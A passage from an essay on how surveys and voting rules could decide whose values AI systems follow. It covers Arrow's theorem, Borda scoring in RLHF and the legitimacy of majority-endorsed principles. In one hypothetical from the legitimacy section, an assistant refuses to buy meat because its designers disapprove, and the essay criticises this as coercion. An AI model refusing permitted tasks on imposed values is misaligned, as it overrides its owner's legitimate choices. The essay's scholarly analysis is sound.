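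CoVal provides the most direct evidence, because the same people ranked the responses and rated the criteria. If the criteria captured what people wanted, the response that best met them should have ranked highest. In the original study, the full criteria put only 61% of response pairs in the same order as the crowd did, and the core criteria 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the shortfall must come from the crude scoring formula and from errors in judging whether a response met a criterion. Still, knowing what people said they wanted helped only modestly in predicting which response they chose, even though the criteria were about that specific request.

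Concrete questions can also reveal agreement that abstract ones hide. "Should an AI refuse requests?" sounds like a question about censorship, and guardrails were among the most controversial subjects in PRISM. CoVal included a more specific case, a request for help adopting a child from Guatemala using forged documents and bribes. Under the core criteria for that request, the chatbot shouldn't give instructions, and should explain the risks and recommend a lawyer. This version of the dataset leaves out dissenting views, so we can't tell from it how close people were to unanimity. But many people who dislike guardrails in general were probably thinking of a chatbot that won't discuss politics or write a violent story, and might be happy for it to refuse to help with forgery.

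None of these studies varied only how abstract the question was. A researcher could do so by randomly assigning people to three versions of a question about the school dispute. One group would vote on the principle "The AI should be balanced". Another would vote on the same principle with a trade-off stated, such as "The AI should be balanced, even when most experts agree". The third would read four answers to a parent's question about the plans and say which they could accept. The researcher would apply the same threshold for consensus to all three. If 90% accepted the principle and no answer got more than 55%, the agreement would have been mostly about the word "balanced". If one answer reached 85%, developers could use it as an example of what the principle means.

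## From survey results to whose values an AI should follow

Suppose a survey goes as well as a survey can. Researchers describe a principle fairly, show people what it would mean in particular cases, and find that most people in every group accept it. A developer who then builds the principle into an AI system is relying on a longer argument, in which X stands for the principle:

| | Premise | Can a survey supply it? |
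|---|---|---|
| 1 | Most respondents in every group surveyed accept X. | Yes |
| 2 | These respondents stand in for everyone whose views should count. | Partly. It can show how well a sample matches a population, but not which population matters. |
| 3 | Their answers are the expression of their views that should count. | Partly. It can show that two questions get different answers, but not which answer to follow. |
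| 4 | Acceptance by most people in every group is the right way to combine views. | No |
| 5 | If the views that count favour X when rightly combined, AI systems should follow X. | No |
| | Therefore, AI systems should follow X. | |

Researchers could ask the public about the missing premises too, but they would still have to decide whom to ask and how to combine the answers. Seth Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that designers can't leave these choices to the AI either, because the choices determine how it would work out an answer. His example is that women in the United States first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. Public support for reflection procedures doesn't solve the problem, since somebody has to decide whose support counts.

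Baum calls the choices behind premises 2, 3 and 4 standing, measurement and aggregation.

### Standing

Most surveys cover only adults, but about a quarter of the world's people are under 15. If 60% of people aged 15 and over accept a principle, support in the whole population could be anywhere from 45% to 70%. Baum thinks leaving out children may not matter much as long as their parents have a say. Future people are at greater risk, because the living tend to care less about distant events, and there could be vastly more people in the future than now.

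His example is a self-driving car that learns from its passengers how fast to go. They save time by going faster, but the pollution affects everyone else, including people not yet born. One study he cites found that energy use per mile varied by 13% depending on how the car was programmed, which would add up to a large amount of energy across all the world's cars.

Animals raise the same problem. Robots already manage livestock in some places, and a robot that learns its values only from farmers could continue the cruelties of factory farming. One that also learned from the animals might treat them better, or in an extreme case set them free. If AI systems had standing, their owners could outvote humanity by making copies of them.

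Someone has to answer for those who can't fill in a questionnaire. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) suggest dedicated representatives for small children and animals, which leaves open who appoints them and how much their votes count. A survey could ask a random half of adults to answer on behalf of a child born in 2100 and the other half to answer for themselves. If the two groups' answers differed, adults answering for themselves would be neglecting what adults think future people need. The survey couldn't show what those people will want.

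### Measurement

The same person can express different values depending on how researchers ask. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future. At a discount rate of 5% a year, $105 next year is worth $100 today. The studies found rates from −6%, meaning people value the future more than the present, to infinity, meaning they place no value on the future. Much of this range seems to come from differences in the studies' methods, so an AI could learn to save for future generations or to ignore them, depending on which study its designers used.

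Behaviour and opinions can also conflict. If an environmentalist drives fast, a car that learns from her driving will speed, while one that learns from her questionnaire answers will save energy. Even a person's stated wish may be unclear, as with the PRISM participants who all asked for truthfulness but explained it in different ways.

Some researchers propose measuring what people would want after ideal reflection. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Baum objects that careful thought can lead to terrible conclusions. For instance, the philosopher David Benatar concluded through careful argument that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. The example is a good reason for caution, but a designer who calls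 Benatar's conclusion terrible is judging it by a moral standard that didn't come from extrapolating what people would want.

People may also answer differently once they know that an AI will act on their answers. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three people rating a chatbot's response from 0 to 10. Two give it a 6, and the third thinks it deserves a 3. The mean is 5 if she answers honestly, but if she exaggerates and gives it a 0, the mean falls to 4, closer to what she wants. The median would be 6 either way, but it wouldn't reflect how much she dislikes the response.

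In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024), Baum warns of a larger version of this problem, in which someone manipulates a society's values to change the AI that follows them. Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, is a crude precedent. It learned from whoever talked to it, and a vocal minority quickly taught it to be obscene.

### Aggregation

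Suppose two countries share a chatbot and disagree about what it should do when experts and the public differ. Under rule A, it gives both views equal space. Under rule B, it says what most experts think.

| | Population | Prefer rule A | Prefer rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger country | 80 million | 60% | 40% |
| Smaller country | 20 million | 20% | 80% |
| **Result if each person counts equally** | | **52%** | **48%** |
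| **Result if each country counts equally** | | **40%** | **60%** |

If the larger country has a share $w$ of the people, rule A's support when each person counts equally is

$$0.6w + 0.2(1-w) = 0.2 + 0.4w$$

so it wins only if $w$ is above three quarters. Counting countries equally gives each person in the smaller one four times as much influence. Counting people equally lets the larger country get its way although four fifths of the smaller one disagree. Neither rule has broad support, because neither has a majority in both countries.

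The United States uses both kinds of weighting. Every state has two senators regardless of population, a 1787 compromise meant to protect small states. Surveys can favour small countries unintentionally. The seven-country survey on regulating AI had about 2,000 respondents in each country, so unless researchers adjust for population, an overall average gives South Africa as much weight as India, which has more than twenty times as many people.

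Each country could have its own AI instead. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to friends who can't agree on a restaurant and split up for dinner. But a national government may need one system for all its citizens, and AI systems with rival goals might come into conflict.

### Training as a vote

Developers already combine people's views, whether or not they think of it as voting. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual training method, they use people's choices between responses to build a reward model, a program that scores any response. They then train the AI to produce responses that score well.

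Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain which voting rule this amounts to. With unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model, the standard method ranks responses to a request in exactly the same order as their Borda scores,

$$\text{Borda}(y) = E_{y'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

which is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers response $y$ to a randomly chosen rival $y'$. Such a rule favours responses that do fairly well against everything, and critics say that it rewards blandness. Many developers first replace people's votes on each pair with the majority's choice. This produces the Copeland rule, under which the response that wins the most pairs comes first.

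The two rules can produce different winners. Suppose response A beats both B and C by 51% to 49%, while B beats C by 90% to 10%. A wins under Copeland because it wins both its contests, but B wins under Borda because its average share is 69.5%, compared with 51% for A. A developer who converts vote shares to majority choices as routine data cleaning may therefore change which response wins.

Conitzer and colleagues therefore want developers to choose their rules deliberately, with help from social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. They expect the resulting systems to be fairer, more accurate on questions of truth, because a diverse group is less likely to miss something important, and more widely accepted. Their own example shows how much depends on the rule. Twenty-three voters rank three options:

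| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

C wins a Borda count. A wins under instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes and transfers them. B wins under ranked pairs, which resolves a Condorcet cycle by ignoring the narrowest victory.

### What Arrow's theorem implies

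Readers might hope for a method that avoids such trouble. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that none can have all of five attractive properties. The methods he studied take each person's ranking of the options, with ties allowed, and produce a single ranking for society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out the conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | A method that fails it |
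|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The method works for every possible combination of rankings. | One that works only if people rank parties along a left–right scale |
| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking, never a cycle. | Majority votes on each pair |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone prefers A to B, society ranks A above B. | A fixed ranking that ignores what people want |
| Non-dictatorship | There is no person whose strict preferences always become society's. | Copying one person's ranking |
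| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Society's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks those two. | A Borda count |

If there are more than two options and a finite number of people, no method meets all five conditions.

Independence is the least obvious of them. Suppose 60 people rank three responses A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. With two points for first place and one for second, B beats A by 140 points to 120. Now the 40 decide C is the worst and rank them B, A, C. A wins by 160 to 140, although nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B.

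The theorem is consistent with people having values in common. If everyone puts the same option first, every method that meets the weak Pareto condition will put it first too. A method can also fail a condition in some imaginable case and cause no trouble in practice, so the theorem doesn't imply that every vote goes wrong. With only two options, majority voting meets all five conditions.

Arrow also considered only methods that work from rankings. A survey that counts how many people find each option acceptable uses different information, so his theorem doesn't rule it out. People may still call an option acceptable only because the others on the list are worse. Some other methods use the strength of people's preferences, but these require a way to compare that strength between people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats such comparisons as an especially hard problem for any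 plan to have an AI maximise humanity's combined preferences.

When people disagree about three or more options, "what society wants" may depend on which condition the aggregation method gives up. Conitzer and colleagues say the usual choice is to relax the independence condition, which still leaves many methods to choose from.

Another response is to have AI systems follow only those preferences that a society clearly shares, as Korinek and Balwit (2022) propose in *Aligned with Whom?*. An AI would be making a mistake if it did something that people generally agree it shouldn't, and it would have no instructions from society on disputed matters. This avoids inventing a consensus, but the AI still has to respond somehow to a question about abortion, and some people will dislike it if the AI declines to answer.

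Baum and the philosopher Iason Gabriel both object that social choice theory can't settle the deeper questions. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) cites Baum's three choices as examples. They are right that no theorem can determine whether animals count or whether a small country deserves extra weight. But Conitzer and colleagues treat these questions as open, including whether every evaluator should have an equal vote. The theory helps by showing what follows from each choice, and developers who ignore it will still use some voting rule.

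### Agreement as evidence

Premise 5, the step from "people favour X" to "AI systems should follow X", needs a reason of its own. One possible reason is that people who agree are probably right. The classic argument for this is Condorcet's jury theorem. If $n$ people, an odd number, vote on a question with two possible answers, and each independently has a chance $p$ of being right, the majority is right with probability

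$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If $p$ is 55%, the majority is right about 84% of the time with 101 voters and 99.9% of the time with 1,001.

In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Andre Steingrüber and Kevin Baum (2025) point out that real voters almost never meet these assumptions. Suppose the 1,001 voters belong to 11 churches of 91 members, and all the members copy their minister. Then there are only 11 independent judgements, and the chance that the majority is right falls from 99.9% to 63%. If the voters are independent but each has only a 45% chance of being right, as might happen in a society with a widespread prejudice, the majority will almost certainly be wrong.

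The argument also assumes that moral questions have correct answers, which many people doubt. If there are correct answers, a large group of moral experts might be better than the public at finding them.

Defenders can reply that weaker versions of the theorem allow for some copying. Agreement is also better evidence when it comes from groups with different traditions, because they are less likely to share the same mistakes. This is a reason to look for support in every group, not only on average. But it is hard to estimate how often people are right about morality without already knowing the answers, so it is hard to say how strong the evidence is.

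### Agreement as a source of legitimacy

People may also have a claim to decide what an AI does to them, whether or not they are right. Steingrüber and Baum imagine an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat because its designers disapprove. If its owner can easily use another assistant or go to the shop, it coerces her no more than a supermarket that sells only vegan food does. But if everybody has to shop through that assistant, its designers are forcing their values on her. On this view, the more people depend on a single AI, the more its rules need their agreement.

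Gabriel thinks designers should look for fair principles that people can endorse despite their moral disagreements, instead of trying to identify the one true morality. He argues that democratic endorsement can make these principles legitimate, and that legitimacy matters most for AI systems that make decisions on a national or international scale.

His approach draws on John Rawls, who called one form of such agreement an overlapping consensus. In an overlapping consensus, people with different religions and philosophies support the same political principles for their own reasons. A Catholic may support religious freedom because she thinks forced faith is worthless, while an atheist may support it because he wants protection from the churches.

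Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a truce, which people keep only while they are too weak to win. Researchers can't distinguish the two with a survey that records only acceptance. They could test for a truce by asking a random half of respondents whether they would still accept the principle if their own group were a large majority.

An overlapping consensus may cover very little. Steingrüber and Baum worry that it will be a "lowest common normative denominator", too thin to guide an AI. Nearly everyone agrees that a chatbot shouldn't help with a murder, but this doesn't settle what it should say about euthanasia. If the designers fill the gap with their own views, they are imposing values again.

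Gabriel's defenders could answer that only the shared principles need to apply to every AI, and that users could choose among differently designed systems for the rest. Steingrüber and Baum themselves recommend safeguards against any one AI becoming the standard. Letting users choose works well for a shopping assistant but not for an AI that advises a court, because the two sides of a case can't each pick a different one.

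Even the procedure for finding agreement depends on disputed values. Someone who thinks only believers should have a say will reject a vote in which everyone counts equally. Designers can argue that equal votes are fair, but they can't show that everyone agrees.

### When the majority is wrong

In the past, majorities supported discrimination that most people now condemn. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) uses this history to argue that a legitimate procedure can still produce bad norms. It proposes a minimum set of explicit principles that AI systems should follow, whatever people prefer.

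Somebody has to write the floor, and that person may be more prejudiced than the majority. *Position* replies that people can at least read and criticise explicit principles, whereas the values in human feedback are mostly hidden and come from whichever people the developer paid. That is a fair point about current training methods, but being able to criticise a rule is much less useful than being able to change it.

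Developers can also guard against error by making an AI's values easy to revise. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a system with replaceable parts, so developers can update how it combines people's views without repeatedly retraining a large model. The paper warns that the choice of jury, questions and voting rule can still make an unrepresentative result look democratic.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use a mathematical model to study what happens if AI systems adapt too slowly. Each simulated person has an assistant with a picture of her values. At every step, the assistant updates its picture by a fraction $\lambda$ of the gap between the picture and her current values, and its influence pulls her values back towards the picture with strength $\alpha$. She also learns from her surroundings at a rate $w$. If the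 values that suit those surroundings drift at a steady speed $v$, and everyone is alike, the equations imply that her values settle at a distance behind them of

$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, she ends up five times as far behind as she would without an assistant. She falls less far behind if the assistant updates faster or influences her less.

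The model shows how an AI that faithfully reflects people's values could hinder the development of those values. It doesn't show that real assistants will, because the pull is an assumption. It also treats the values that suit the surroundings as the best ones, so a dissident in a cruel society would count as falling behind. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change can be a moral duty.

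Values that are easy to revise can also change for the worse. If an AI gives up its objection to slavery whenever enough people ask it to, a propaganda campaign could lead it to help enslave people. Designers could make some principles much harder to change than others, as many constitutions do, but they would have to decide which ones to protect.

### Shared values or open options

John P. Nelson is more optimistic about present values. In *What Do We Want From AI?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), he argues that every society already has public values, goals that almost everyone endorses even if they disagree about how to reach them. He cites a survey of more than 2,000 Americans by the policy scholar Barry Bozeman. Over 90% supported each of six values: physical safety, physical liberty, gender equality, equal civil rights, free speech and religious freedom. Over 80% supported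 privacy, access to health care, economic opportunity and the protection of minority interests.

The figures for the first six show only that at least 40% of respondents supported all six, though the true share is probably much higher. The bigger difficulty is that these values are abstract. Nelson notes that everyone supports fairness in the abstract but people disagree "vehemently" about it in practice, and the same is true of free speech. He would use public values as a checklist for designing or regulating AI, and let citizens work out the details through discussion and experiments in individual states. That is a sensible use for them, but most of the hard decisions would still have to be made in working out those details.

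The philosopher William MacAskill puts more weight on how often people have been wrong about the ideal society. He thinks humanity should aim for "viatopia", a state from which society could reach an excellent future, whatever that turns out to be. A teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do in life can still see the point of a good education. For a society, the equivalents might include wealth, scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe, and the freedom to debate and change its values.

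The two approaches often recommend the same thing. Free speech and physical safety are on Bozeman's list, and they also help a society discover its mistakes. The approaches conflict when nearly everyone wants to permanently rule out an option. Suppose 95% of people want AI systems to prevent anyone from ever genetically enhancing their children. Someone who follows public values has a strong reason to agree, while a supporter of viatopia would at least want later generations to be able to reverse the decision.

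Keeping options open isn't neutral either. Someone who believes that her religion has already revealed the best way to live may see little point in protecting alternatives, and some options, such as bringing back slavery, seem worth closing. Viatopia is also easy to support as a general idea. To test whether people accept what it involves, a survey would have to name a future that each respondent finds repugnant and ask whether she would let her grandchildren choose it.
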